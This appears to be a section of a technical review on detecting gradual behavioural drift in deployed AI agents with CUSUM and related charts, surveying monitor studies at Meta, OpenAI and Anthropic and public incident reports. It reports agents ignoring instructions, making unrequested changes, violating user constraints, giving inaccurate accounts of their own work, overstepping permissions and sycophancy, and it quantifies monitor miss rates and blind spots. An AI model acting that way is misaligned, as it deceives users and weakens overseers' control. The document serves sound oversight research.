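A chart of the trigger rate can only detect changes that alter the number of triggers. Searching recent transcripts for anything that looks different could reveal changes that no existing trigger captures, but a search through hundreds of features will always find one that has risen by chance. In their study of monitoring by betting, Zhou and colleagues show how a detector can search freely and still control false alarms.

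The detector needs a calibration set, a sample of observations from before any change. It then repeats four steps for each new observation:

1. Before the observation arrives, it estimates from the stream so far when a change might have begun, and trains a classifier to separate the data after that point from the data before it.
2. The classifier gives the new observation a score between 0 (resembles the older data) and 1 (resembles the newer data).
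3. It also scores every member of the calibration set, and the detector subtracts their average from the new observation's score.
4. The detector updates the imaginary gambler's wealth as the e-detectors described earlier do, with this difference as the return and a fixed stake of 0.5.

The classifier can differ at every step because it is always fixed before the observation it scores. Suppose it has picked up a pattern that arose by chance. If nothing has changed, that pattern is no more common in the next observation than in the calibration set, so the average difference is about zero and the gambler gains nothing.

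The calibration set has to stay out of the training data. A classifier that had memorised those observations would give them low scores, so every fresh observation would look new by comparison.

Zhou and colleagues' proof requires a large calibration set, but in their simulations of unchanged data, 30 observations were enough for the average run length (ARL0) to reach its target. It fell short only with about ten observations and a target of 10,000 steps. Each simulated stream drew its own calibration set, so these results are averages over favourable and unfavourable sets. A company has only one set, and the earlier results on thirty-day baselines suggest that its ARL0 could be far from the average.

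Thirty observations are also far too few for rare events. If 0.5% of tasks trigger the monitor, a set of 30 tasks contains no triggers 86% of the time. The calibration average is then zero, so a task without a trigger leaves the gambler's wealth unchanged, while each trigger multiplies it by 1.5. Even with a required ARL0 of 3.65 million tasks (a year in the running example), this detector would raise a false alarm in about half a day. If the set contains one trigger, the calibration average is 3.3%, and the detector would probably miss even a fivefold rise. The company could calibrate on thirty days instead of thirty tasks, but the baseline would again have an error of 1.3 triggers a day.

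The stake of 0.5 also matters because, with an accurate baseline, it suits a rise of about 50% in the trigger rate. After a rise of 20%, the gambler's wealth would tend to shrink between additions of a new dollar.

### Restaurant reviews, birds and clinical notes

Zhou and colleagues compared several detectors that learn in this way. One used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of a text or image. Another used a language model to list key phrases in each observation, grouped the phrases into topics, and had the model write yes-or-no questions about the topics that had changed most. A third averaged the wealth of the first two.

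The competing detectors used scores fixed in advance, such as an observation's distance from a typical one or its similarity to a written description of the expected change. They applied conformal martingales to these scores because Zhou and colleagues' own method was more conservative with fixed scores.

| Data | Known change | Fastest practical detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambience rise from 52% to 88% | Questions, then the average of the two |
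| Photographs of seabirds | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64% | Average of the two, then questions |
| Photographs of seabirds | White crowns rise from 30% to 95% | Average of the two, then questions, with the other learning detectors close behind |
| Clinicians' edits to AI-written notes | The vendor updates the model | Average of the two, and embeddings |

In the first three experiments, each stream had 50 observations before the change and 300 after it. The delay was the average number of observations from the change to the alarm or the end of the stream, so a missed change counted as 300. Zhou and colleagues plotted these delays against the required ARL0. For comparison, Lorden's formula gives an ideal delay of about 19 reviews at an ARL0 of 300 for a detector set in advance to count mentions of ambience.

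The detector that wrote questions was only slightly slower on the reviews than one that was given the true difference between the old and new data. It soon wrote questions such as whether a review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere. A fixed detector was slow even though it started with a written description of this change. Knowing what will change is evidently not enough if the score measures it badly. A company that writes a new trigger for an expected kind of misbehaviour faces the same risk.

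Zhou and colleagues checked for false alarms by running the detectors that don't use a language model on 100 unchanged streams for each of the three changes to reviews and photographs. The results were consistent with the required ARL0 or better. They argue that the guarantee extends to the detector that writes questions, because the language model only chooses features from past data. They did not measure false alarms on the clinical notes.

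The clinical experiment comes closest to monitoring a deployed agent. An AI scribe drafts notes for doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, who correct them before signing. Each observation was the set of edits to one rheumatology note. The vendor updated the scribe's model on February 25, 2026, without disclosing what it had changed. Zhou and colleagues used 300 notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after. All the learning detectors found the change substantially faster than the fixed ones.

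The questions also helped to explain the change. Questions about unneeded content in the drafts, or about its removal, had a positive answer for an average of 79% of notes before the update and 60% after it. Rheumatologists also reported that the new drafts were better organised and contained less unnecessary information.

A doctor's edit resembles a minor trigger, since it usually concerns a small fault and matters mainly when such faults become more or less frequent. The doctors are therefore the monitor, and their behaviour can change too. If they came to trust the scribe and read its drafts less carefully, they would make fewer edits even if the drafts were no better. Judging by the doctors' comments, better drafts are the more likely explanation here, but the edits alone could not establish that.

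The experiment also leaves out much of what makes a slow change hard to find. Each stream contained notes drawn at random from the two periods, which removes weekly cycles, runs of bad days and any gradual trend within the 60 days. The change in every stream was a single step. The language model also added a median cost of $13.59 for a clinical stream of up to 250 notes.

### The first words of a hallucination

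*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* measures how much a CUSUM adds to a good score. It uses RAGTruth, a collection of language-model texts in which people have marked the hallucinated passages. Of the 2,700 texts in the test set, 943 contain at least one such passage. The study compares detectors at an ARL0 of 100 tokens.

| Detector | Average delay, in tokens |
|---|---|
| Linear score for each token | 30.8 |
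| Non-linear score for each token | 17.9 |
| Non-linear score with a CUSUM | 13.4 |
| Recurrent network with a CUSUM | 11.5 |

A recurrent network carries information forward from earlier tokens, so it already accumulates some evidence. Most of the improvement came from the better score, which cut the delay by 12.9 tokens. Adding a CUSUM to that score cut the delay by another 4.5 tokens, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 7.1. Across five retrainings of the detectors with different random seeds, the CUSUM cut the delay by an average of 3.4 tokens. The change in delay from the final step, to the recurrent network, was within the range of chance.

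These delays cover only the hallucinations that a detector caught, which was less than half in every case. With misses counted at the longest possible delay, the average was 56 to 66 tokens. When the study added a CUSUM to the recurrent network, the average delay for detected cases fell from 13.4 tokens to 11.5, but the share of hallucinations detected also fell, from 30% to 24%. If the newly missed hallucinations were the ones it had been slowest to detect, the average would fall even if the detector found none of the others sooner.

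The criterion for a detection is also lenient, because an alarm at any point after the first hallucinated token counts, even though the average hallucinated passage is only about 11 tokens long. With a false alarm every 100 tokens, some of the detections are probably chance alarms later in the text. An ARL0 of 100 tokens would also be too short for many uses, because the average text has about 120 tokens.

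The recurrent network's score supplies about 0.78 nats of evidence per token, close to the 0.94 nats per day that trigger counts supply in the running example after a 20% rise. For an ARL0 of 100, Lorden's formula gives a delay of 5.9 tokens, but the actual delay was almost twice as long. The formula assumes independent observations, whereas neighbouring scores had a correlation of 0.94. Daily trigger counts are unlikely to be so strongly correlated, but the result shows that a calculated delay can be much shorter than the measured one.

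The study also found that faithful and hallucinated text differed more in the spread of the measurements than in their averages. The difference in averages accounted for only 0.40 of the 3.5 nats available, and a CUSUM that looks for a higher average can't use the rest. The same problem would arise if an agent began to alternate between unusually good and bad days, because its average trigger rate would stay the same.

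### Providers that run the same model

An agent's behaviour can depend on which company runs its model, because providers of the same open-weight model don't all run it equally well. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List* that Llama 3.3 70B answered 96% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly at one provider and 56% at another.

The FACET system sends each query to the cheapest provider that has passed a quality test for that type of task. It then uses a Bernoulli CUSUM to compare each approved provider's accuracy with its accuracy at the time of approval, and a second check to compare the provider with the others. The CUSUM is designed to detect a fall of about ten percentage points and has a threshold of ln(100), or about 4.6.

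By Lorden's argument, that threshold guarantees an average of only 100 answers before a false alarm (ARL0). The real average is higher, at 2,000 to 3,000 answers for a provider that starts at 96% accuracy, according to an approximation like Siegmund's. The same approximation gives a detection delay of about ten answers if accuracy falls to 56%, and about 50 if it falls to 86%. He et al. instead measured the share of queries that went to a provider below the required quality.

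FACET was tested by replaying recorded answers and making an approved provider deteriorate partway through. A router that only retested every provider after each 400 queries sent 17.3% of queries to a provider below the required quality. Adding FACET's two checks, a CUSUM test and a comparison with other providers, reduced this to 0.45%. The CUSUM test was essential because the comparison failed to catch a deteriorating provider that was handling most of the traffic.

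These results concern sudden failures. When quality declined gradually, FACET's detector let 5.3% of queries go to a provider below the required quality, compared with 1.3% for the best rival. The total shortfall in quality was the same for both, so the extra queries must have gone to providers that were only slightly below standard. He and colleagues acknowledge that sliding-window methods can detect smooth changes earlier. The result for gradual decline is the study's most relevant to behavioural drift, and it is evidence against using the CUSUM with these settings.

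They also tested FACET with an unreliable judge of the answers. Random errors in 20% of the judgements led FACET to send 95–97% of traffic to its expensive fallback provider. A judge biased towards the failing provider was more dangerous. When it marked 70% of that provider's wrong answers as correct, 7.4% of queries went to a provider below the required quality, and at 90% the figure was 37%. Checking a random 5% of answers against the true ones reduced these figures to 2.3% and 7.1%. This supports the earlier advice to keep some test of the agent that does not depend on the monitor.

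He and colleagues then ran FACET on live traffic for 36 hours, with 538 queries and 12 providers. FACET moved most of the traffic to a cheaper provider, but no provider's quality collapsed, so the run did not test detection. FACET also falsely quarantined providers based on a few answers to coding problems, which led the team to require larger samples. In the team's separate measurements over 43 days, the best choice of provider changed six times across the combinations of model and task they compared. Only one of these changes was due to a decline in quality, so a live test of detection might have to run for a long time.

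### A comparison at unequal false-alarm rates

Only one of these studies covers monitoring language-model agents over a whole workflow. In *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, Shukla (2025) simulated logs from agents that modernise software, check data and draft credit memos. Shukla then added four kinds of fault, including goal drift, in which agents depart from their specification. The proposed method tracks five groups of measurements, such as safety and cost. It raises an alarm if any one group departs from its recent average or the combination of all five is unusual.

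| Method | Delay for goal drift, in seconds | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits on each measurement | 12.3 | 4.5% |
| Unusual combinations only | 10.1 | 3.1% |
| Moving averages only | 9.8 | 2.8% |
| Both together | 5.6 | 0.9% |

The combined method had both the shortest delay and the fewest false positives, so the unequal false-positive rates don't explain its lead. But the size of its lead at equal rates is unknown. In the paper's summary, the reduction in delay compared with moving averages is given as 1.6 to 3.3 seconds across the types of fault, but in the table it is 4.2 seconds for goal drift.

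For gradual drift, Shukla does compare the methods at equal error rates. When both caught 90% of faults with a 10% false-positive rate, the combined method was 22% faster than moving averages alone. These error rates are far too high for monitoring deployed agents. Shukla also used logs of 8,400 events from a real office assistant over two weeks, or 600 a day. If the false-positive rate applies to each event, even a rate of 0.9% would mean about five false alarms a day.

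The moving-average part of Shukla's method also differs from a standard EWMA chart, because it compares the latest value with the moving average instead of comparing the moving average with a fixed baseline. Suppose the daily trigger count rises by 0.25 every day, as in the earlier example. With Shukla's weight of 0.25, the moving average stays only 0.75 triggers behind the count. Ordinary daily variation is about seven triggers, so this part of the method would almost never detect the increase.

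The office logs come from the right kind of system and cover almost enough time to be useful. Two people labelled the anomalies in them with good agreement, but Shukla gives no separate results for these logs.

### A threshold that adjusts itself

A company may not know which threshold will give the false-alarm rate it wants, especially if its triggers arrive in clusters. Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, proposes a CUSUM that finds its own threshold. The paper's algorithm updates the threshold *h* after every observation:

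*h* (next) = *h* + step × (alarm − *α*)

Here "alarm" is 1 if the chart raises an alarm and 0 otherwise, and *α* is the intended share of observations with an alarm. Each alarm raises the threshold a lot, and each observation without one lowers it a little. If *α* is 5%, the two effects balance when one observation in 20 sets off an alarm. The steps shrink over time so that the threshold can settle.

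The paper's theoretical section states the rule with the opposite sign. It replaces "alarm" with a quantity that is 1 when the sum is below the threshold, meaning there is no alarm. Each observation without an alarm would then raise the threshold and each alarm would lower it slightly, so the threshold would climb without limit and the chart would stop raising alarms. The proof that the alarm rate settles at *α* needs the algorithm's version of the rule, so implementations should use that one.

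Even with the right sign, a fixed long-run alarm rate is a poor goal when behaviour is drifting, because the rule counts true and false alarms alike. In the running example, suppose the company sets *α* to one alarm a year and the mean then rises permanently from 50 triggers a day to 60. The sum now grows by about five a day, so the chart raises an alarm roughly every five days. If the threshold could adapt fully, it would rise from 23 to about 1,880, and the chart would again raise one alarm a year even though the agents were still producing ten extra triggers a day. This is the same fault as in a moving baseline, except that the threshold, rather than the baseline, adjusts to the drift.

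The shrinking steps limit the damage. With Alqithami's step sizes and one update a day, an alarm after a year raises the threshold by only about 0.03 triggers, so a late change would keep setting off alarms for a long time. But the threshold would also fall by less than 0.1 triggers in a whole year without an alarm. The rule can adjust the threshold to give one alarm in 20 observations, but adjusting it to give one alarm a year would take far too long.

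A company could instead set the threshold by replaying data from quiet days, then raise it only when investigators find that an alarm was false. This still assumes that investigators can tell true alarms from false ones. If the company raised the threshold after every inconclusive investigation, the chart would gradually stop detecting minor drift.

Alqithami tested the whole system on simulated agents that learned by trial and error, without language models. The agents shared a limited resource or contributed to a common fund, and in some runs up to 10% of them began to misbehave at step 200 of 2,000. The median detection delay was 71 steps, although the paper's theoretical section gives nine. The paper doesn't report a measured false-alarm rate for either figure. At its overall limit of one alarm per 20 steps, chance alone would produce an alarm within 14 steps half the time, so the detector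 probably raised alarms much less often than that in these runs.

### How the changes compare in size

The experiments with yes-or-no outcomes can be put on a common scale. If the share of positive outcomes changes from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the average evidence in one observation, which determines the delay of a CUSUM, is

*D* = *p*₁ × ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*₁) × ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀))

| Change | Before and after | Evidence per observation, in nats |
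|---|---|---|
| Birds with white crowns | 30% to 95% | 0.96 |
| Correct answers from a provider that collapses | 96% to 56% | 0.75 |
| Birds with yellow bills | 17% to 64% | 0.55 |
| Reviews that mention ambience | 52% to 88% | 0.30 |
| Notes with unneeded content | 79% to 60% | 0.09 |
| Tasks that trigger the monitor | 0.5% to 0.6% | 0.00009 |

One restaurant review provides as much evidence as about 3,100 agent tasks. Volume makes up for this. A company that runs 10,000 tasks a day collects nearly as much evidence daily as one photograph of a white-crowned bird provides.

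However, that evidence arrives over days or weeks, during which users may assign different work, a tool may break, or the company may update its monitor. A detector that finds a change within 20 shuffled reviews has not been tested under these conditions. The experiments show that detectors can find abrupt changes in real data while controlling false alarms, but they provide little evidence about whether an alarm after six weeks on a live stream of triggers would be due to the agents.

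### An experiment with weeks of minor triggers

A direct test would need an agent whose drift the experimenter controls. One practical way is to prepare two versions of the agent, an ordinary one and one that violates the policy twice as often. The experimenter could produce the second version by fine-tuning, as Kaplan did with measured amounts of harmful data. Sending it a growing share of sessions would then create gradual drift of known size without dozens of intermediate versions.

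Both versions would first attempt the same four weeks of recorded tasks in a sandbox, where their mistakes can't do harm. At 10,000 tasks a day, the ordinary version should produce about 1,400 triggers and the careless one about 1,680. The difference is about five standard errors, which is enough to confirm that the change is roughly the intended size. The ordinary version has to run in the sandbox too, because the sandbox may affect the number of triggers.

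The experimenter could then assemble many artificial deployments from blocks of several consecutive days and estimate each deployment's baseline from its first thirty days.

| Deployment | What changes | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Nothing | No alarm |
| Step | The careless version takes over on one day | Alarm, due to the agent |
| Ramp | The careless version takes another tenth of sessions each week | Alarm, due to the agent |
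| Workload | Infrastructure work grows from 20% to 30% of tasks | No alarm, or one due to the workload |
| Monitor | A new monitor has a higher false-positive rate | Alarm, due to the monitor |
| Hidden drift | The ramp, while infrastructure work declines | Alarm, although the total hardly changes |

Every chart should have the same ARL0, say 365 days. Its threshold should be set on one group of unchanged deployments and checked on another. Run lengths without a change have a standard deviation about equal to their mean, so measuring the ARL0 to within 10% takes about 400 unchanged deployments, each continued until it raises an alarm. The results should include the changes each chart missed, the number of violations before each alarm, and how much the ARL0 varies between baselines.

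Four weeks of recordings are too short to capture variations that take months, so a live trial would have to follow. Twenty low-risk internal deployments could run for half a year, with the careless version phased into ten of them. Someone outside the monitoring team would choose the starting dates and keep them secret. The ten unchanged deployments would provide five years of records. The charts would raise about five false alarms in that time if their ARL0 were a year, but about 28 if clustered triggers had cut it to 66 days, as in the earlier calculation.

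## Trigger records and incident reports from deployed agents

Records from real deployments show how common triggers are, how strongly they cluster and how companies have discovered changes in behaviour, but they cannot replace such a trial.

### Five weeks of flags at Meta

Nanda and colleagues ran their monitors on 42,807 trajectories drawn at random from five consecutive weeks of coding work at Meta. The monitors flagged 12,499 of them, or 29.2%. Ignored instructions (16.0%) and failed tool calls (14.0%) were the most common problems, followed by unrequested changes (6.6%) and loops (5.2%).

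The two Claude models in the study's comparison were Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. If all 8,000 trajectories that Meta monitors each day had switched from Sonnet to Opus at once, the change would have shown up much sooner in charts of some of the four problems than others.

| Problem | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Flags a day | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored instructions | 18.7% | 13.2% | 1,495 → 1,055 | 3 hours |
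| Loops | 2.2% | 3.6% | 174 → 287 | 6 hours |
| Unrequested changes | 6.6% | 5.2% | 524 → 416 | 14 hours |
| Failed tool calls | 11.0% | 11.1% | 879 → 886 | 8 weeks |

The delays assume a separate Bernoulli CUSUM chart for each problem, tuned to the change in its row, with an average of 365 days before a false alarm (ARL0). For ignored instructions, the chart needs only about 900 trajectories to detect the change. The difference in failed tool calls could easily be due to chance, so its delay applies only if the difference is real. A single chart of all flags, designed to detect increases, would have missed the growth in loops because the total number of flags fell from about 3,070 to 2,640 a day.

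With this many flags, random variation is hardly a problem. Meta's monitors would report about 1,280 ignored instructions on an average day, with a standard deviation of 33, and a CUSUM could detect a lasting rise of 2% in less than two weeks. But a rise that small can have many causes. If agents ignored instructions in 20% of code reviews and 15% of other work, an increase of six or seven percentage points in code reviews' share of the work would be enough. A chart this sensitive would raise alarms constantly unless it adjusted for the workload, and most of the effort would go into finding the cause of each alarm.

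The comparison between the models has the same weakness. Nanda and colleagues don't say how tasks were divided between them, and engineers may have saved harder jobs for the more expensive model. Loops were also more common in the five-week sample than with either Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, so other models, or the same models in other weeks, must have looped more often.

Meta's experiment with automatic corrections is better evidence of cause. For 15 days, half of the traffic went to agents that received a corrective message when a monitor flagged them, and the other half went to agents that did not. Tool calls failed 5.07% of the time in the first group and 5.29% in the second. Any change in the work or the monitor affected both groups equally, whereas in a before-and-after comparison it could have accounted for such a small difference. A company can use the same method after an update by keeping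 a small share of sessions on the old version for a few weeks, though this won't reveal a fault that affects both versions.

The corrections also lower the trigger rate, with no change to the model. In a separate test, the monitors flagged 18.6% of 3,864 checks when they only observed and 15.1% of 4,168 checks when they also corrected the agent, a drop of almost a fifth. Nanda and colleagues report a very small *p*-value for this difference, but it overstates the evidence. The checks came from only 711 and 759 trajectories, and the test treated repeated checks of one trajectory as independent.

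### What changed in 20,574 coding sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* covers a much longer period. Its researchers collected sessions from 1,639 public code repositories and used a language model to find episodes where a user objected to something the agent had done. A second pass discarded nearly half of the candidates as unsupported, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

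From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell by about 0.12, according to the fitted trend. Violations of users' constraints and agents' inaccurate reports about their own work both made up a growing share of the episodes. Agents, users and recording tools could each have contributed to these changes.

Sessions in code editors had 0.132 episodes per user message, compared with 0.051 on the command line, where users tend to delegate larger jobs. Command-line sessions became more common later in the period, partly because one of the two data sources contained only command-line sessions and did not begin until January 2026. A complete move from editors to the command line would lower the average rate by 0.08, two thirds of the fitted decline, without any improvement in the agents. The actual move was partial, so it probably explains less than that.

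The shift also affects the mix of failures. Constraint violations appear in 49% of command-line episodes and 32% of editor episodes. If the command line's share of episodes grew from 10% to 60%, the overall share of constraint violations would rise from 34% to 43%, even if the rate within each setting stayed the same. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis for each setting separately. The share of constraint violations still rose significantly in both. The share of inaccurate self-reports also rose in both, but so slightly that chance could explain it.

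Even the result for constraint violations doesn't show that agents broke more rules. If total episodes fall from 10 to 5 per 100 messages while the share of constraint violations rises from 30% to 45%, violations fall from 3 to 2.25 per 100 messages. Agents that write better code leave users with fewer bugs to complain about, so complaints about other problems make up a larger share. A company should chart the rate of each type of trigger and check those rates when the shares change.

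Users may also have changed. The study relies on them to report problems, since an episode counts only if someone complains. A user who fixes a bug without complaining produces no trigger. Users who write down more rules also give the agent more to violate. The researchers acknowledge that the trends mix changes in the models with changes in the settings, which they could not separate because most of the records don't identify the model.

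The study also provides a rare measurement of how triggers cluster over time. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without any. This is a correlation of about 0.18 between neighbouring sessions. If the correlation decayed geometrically across later sessions, totals over many sessions would have about 45% more variance than if sessions were independent. In the running example, this would reduce the ARL0 of the CUSUM tuned to a 10% rise from 365 days to about 130. Part of the correlation probably comes from lasting differences between repositories, which would affect a chart less.

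### Rare alerts inside OpenAI

OpenAI's internal monitoring has the opposite problem from Meta's, because its published alerts are rare. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company monitored tens of millions of coding trajectories in five months, and about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts. No conversation outside testing triggered the highest level. The system covered more than 99.9% of the traffic.

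That is between six and seven moderate alerts a day. If they arrived independently at a constant rate, a CUSUM tuned to a 20% rise would take about three weeks to detect such a rise at an ARL0 of 365 days. The large number of trajectories doesn't make detection faster, because the speed depends almost entirely on the number of alerts.

Many of these alerts came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system. If half did, doubling the usual amount of testing would raise the total by 50%. Excluding the tests would leave about 3.3 alerts a day, and detecting a 20% rise would then take about five weeks. During the five months, OpenAI also responded to one incident by rewriting a prompt that had encouraged the behaviour, and similar incidents became less frequent. A chart could have shown the size of that improvement, but Tarre gives only the total.

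OpenAI's monitor flagged every case that employees reported through other channels. This is encouraging, but employees mostly report what they notice, and OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how many violations the monitor misses in ordinary work. The company also checks each trajectory with several monitors, some of them older models. This could make a long record easier to interpret, because when the company replaces one monitor, the others stay the same.

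Low-severity flags would be more useful than moderate alerts for detecting gradual drift. OpenAI's system gives every case a severity level, but Tarre doesn't report how many cases were at the lower levels.

### Anthropic's classifier and its updates

Anthropic has published the most detailed error rates for a monitor in everyday use, some of them in its later announcement that auto mode would become the default. The running example uses the first two rates below.

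| Test | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions by employees' agents | 10,000 | 0.4% blocked |
| Real cases of agents overstepping | 52 | 17% missed |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% missed |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, before and after an update | Not given | 12% missed, then 7% |

The 17% is the most relevant figure for ordinary misbehaviour, but with only 52 cases its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Most of the monitor's apparent improvement over time, from 17% to 11% to 7%, comes from using different tests. Only the 12% and 7% figures come from testing two versions on the same kind of attack.

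A more sensitive monitor can take longer to detect drift. The classifier has two stages, and both could supply triggers. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reviews those flags. The first stage misses fewer of the real cases (6.6%) but flags 8.5% of harmless actions. In the running example, it would produce about 860 triggers a day, compared with 50 from the second stage. If the agents' violations doubled, a chart of first-stage flags would take about 36 days to detect the change, while a chart of final blocks would take five. The increase in true triggers is the same in both charts, but it is harder to detect in the first because that chart contains 17 times as many flags.

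In August 2026, Anthropic said it had given the classifier new rules about sharing data, as well as information about whether a repository was public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. On a fresh set of attacks, the classifier as updated after Apollo's attacks caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. In the running example, raising sensitivity from 88% to 93% adds fewer than one trigger a day, while raising the false-positive rate by 0.1 percentage points would add ten. Anthropic gave no new false-positive rate for ordinary work.

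Gusto, a payroll company, reported that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May had included at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the blocks could be mostly false positives, mostly real oversteps or any mixture. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session in which the classifier checks 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of a mistaken block.

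In the August tests, testers had to approve or reject an agent's commands, one of which Anthropic's research vendor had replaced with a clearly dangerous one. They rejected the dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A company that tracks how often its users reject commands could therefore see the rate fall during long sessions simply because tired users approve more.

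### One user's log of minor triggers

A public record from March 2026 comes closer than any of these to the data required for a control chart. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, the GitHub user benvanik (2026) gave dated counts from a script that monitored Claude Code for more than 30 phrases, including excuses such as "not caused by my changes" and needless requests for permission to continue. When the agent tried to stop with one of these phrases, the script made it carry on. Claude wrote the analysis from the user's logs.

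| March 2026 | 8 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers | 8 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 14 | 43 | 10 | 28 | 10 | 14 | 25 | 4 |

The analysis reports no triggers before March 8 and concludes that the model had become worse. The jump from zero to about ten a day is clear without a control chart. But the user had added each phrase to the script after an incident, so the list of monitored phrases grew during the measurement period. The zero could mean that the agent never used these phrases, or that nobody was looking for them yet.

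The workload also grew, as the user went from running one to three sessions at a time to more than five or ten. The analysis counts 1,498 requests to the model in February and 119,341 in March. At March's rate of triggers per request, February would have produced only about two triggers, with an 11% chance of none. The February request count is doubtful, though, because the same table lists 5,608 user prompts for that month, and each prompt needs at least one request.

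On March 7 the user made 11,721 requests, which should have produced about 17 triggers at the average March rate, but the log has none. A heavier workload therefore can't explain why the triggers began the next day. Either the agent's behaviour changed or the user started or extended the script at about that time.

The counts also vary far more than expected under a Poisson distribution. On the 12 listed days, the variance is about nine times the mean, compared with twice the mean in the earlier example of clustered triggers. If the six missing days had no triggers, the ratio is 14. A Poisson chart with the average of these 18 days as its baseline would have raised alarms on March 18, 21 and 24, although the analysis treats the whole period as equally bad. Heavy use on some days could explain much of this variation, but the log doesn't give daily session counts, so this can't be checked.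 The log's stated total is 173, but its daily counts add up to 176 and its five categories to 149.

Other measurements in the analysis adjust for the amount of work. The agent read 6.6 files for each edit up to February 12, and 2.0 after March 8. But the sharpest weekly drop, from 21.8 to 6.3, came between the last week of January and the first week of February, during the period labelled "good" in the analysis. A change in the user's projects could also have lowered the ratio. InfoQ (2026) attributes an audit of the same number of session files to Stella Laurenzo. It notes that the symptoms in the audit fit Anthropic's later explanation, but that Anthropic did not confirm every claim.

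### What revealed changes that companies had missed

That explanation is one of several detailed accounts of faults in deployed models. The accounts show who noticed each fault and, through their dates, how long it lasted.

| Change | Start | What revealed it | Time until the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o became too agreeable | April 24, 2025 | User feedback and internal signals after launch | 4 days to the start of the rollback |
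| Faults in the servers running Claude | August 5, 2025 | User reports | 30 days for the longest |
| ChatGPT's fondness for goblins | November 2025 or earlier | User complaints, then a word count | About 4 months |
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | March 4, 2026 | User feedback | 34 days |
| Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning | March 26, 2026 | User reports | 15 days |
| Claude Code's new length limits | April 16, 2026 | A broader set of tests | 4 days |

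In the first case, the usual measurements were misleading. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update did well in automatic tests and that the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. Its release process had no test for excessive agreement. Users' complaints might even have fallen, because people often like being agreed with. OpenAI now treats this kind of behaviour as a possible reason to block a release.

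Anthropic's 2025 faults were harder to recognise because they overlapped. Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) quotes the company's notice that one bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 and became worse on August 29. A second bug began on August 26. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the three faults sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some answers, and made the system choose poorer answers too often. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problem at first looked like normal variation. The company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that it had identified the causes by September 12, about a week after the second bug ended.

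A chart of triggers might have helped here. If the first bug affected 1% of tasks and made those tasks ten times as likely to trigger a monitor, the trigger rate would have risen by 9%. In the running example, the CUSUM tuned to a 10% rise would detect the rise after about 17 days on average, a week before the bug became worse. But the 1% and the tenfold increase are guesses, and odd characters in an answer might not trigger a monitor that looks for policy violations.

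ChatGPT's mentions of goblins are a good example of a minor trigger, since one mention is harmless and only the frequency matters. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked the team to include "goblin" in the check. Use of the word had risen by 175%, and of "gremlin" by 52%, but at the time nobody found this especially alarming. The habit returned more strongly some months later. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* attributes it to a faulty reward in training. One optional personality, "Nerdy", accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the others did. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026.

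Any control chart could have detected a rise of 175%, but nobody had a reason to track the word "goblin" before it appeared. Once investigators knew which word to count, they would have found the source much sooner with a separate chart for each personality.

Anthropic had chosen Claude Code's lower reasoning setting to make answers faster. Its own tests had shown slightly worse results, but it considered the faster answers worth it. Users disagreed, and Anthropic learned from them how much the change mattered. The caching bug, however, was a surprise. It got past code reviews and automated tests, two unrelated internal experiments helped to hide it, and the team needed more than a week to find the cause. Many employees were also using different builds from the public one.

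The length limits had passed several weeks of testing. One test showed a 3% drop only when engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. If that means a fall from 70% to 67% of tasks solved, detecting it reliably in a single comparison would take about 3,800 independent tasks for each version. Small test sets therefore can't rule out changes of this size, but a busy deployment handles that many tasks in a few hours.

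These cases are a biased sample of behavioural changes because they include only those that somebody noticed and a company chose to describe. They can't show how often agents drift or how many changes are never found. A timely warning from a chart would also leave little public record, because the company could fix the fault before it became news.

### Testing the same model name a year later

Repeated tests can reveal changes that no user reports. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. The audit made 248,400 calls in total across three rounds, in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Only one of the four models in the first round was still available by the same route and under the same name a year later. Its pattern of bias had changed significantly.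 It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage was about four fifths of its original size.

Testing the same business pitch twice gives cleaner evidence than a change in a live trigger rate, because the input stayed the same and Facchini could read the decisions directly, without a monitor. But it doesn't show when the change happened. The first test was in September and the next was a year later, so the change could have happened on any day in between. If every day was equally likely, the average delay in detecting it would be six months.

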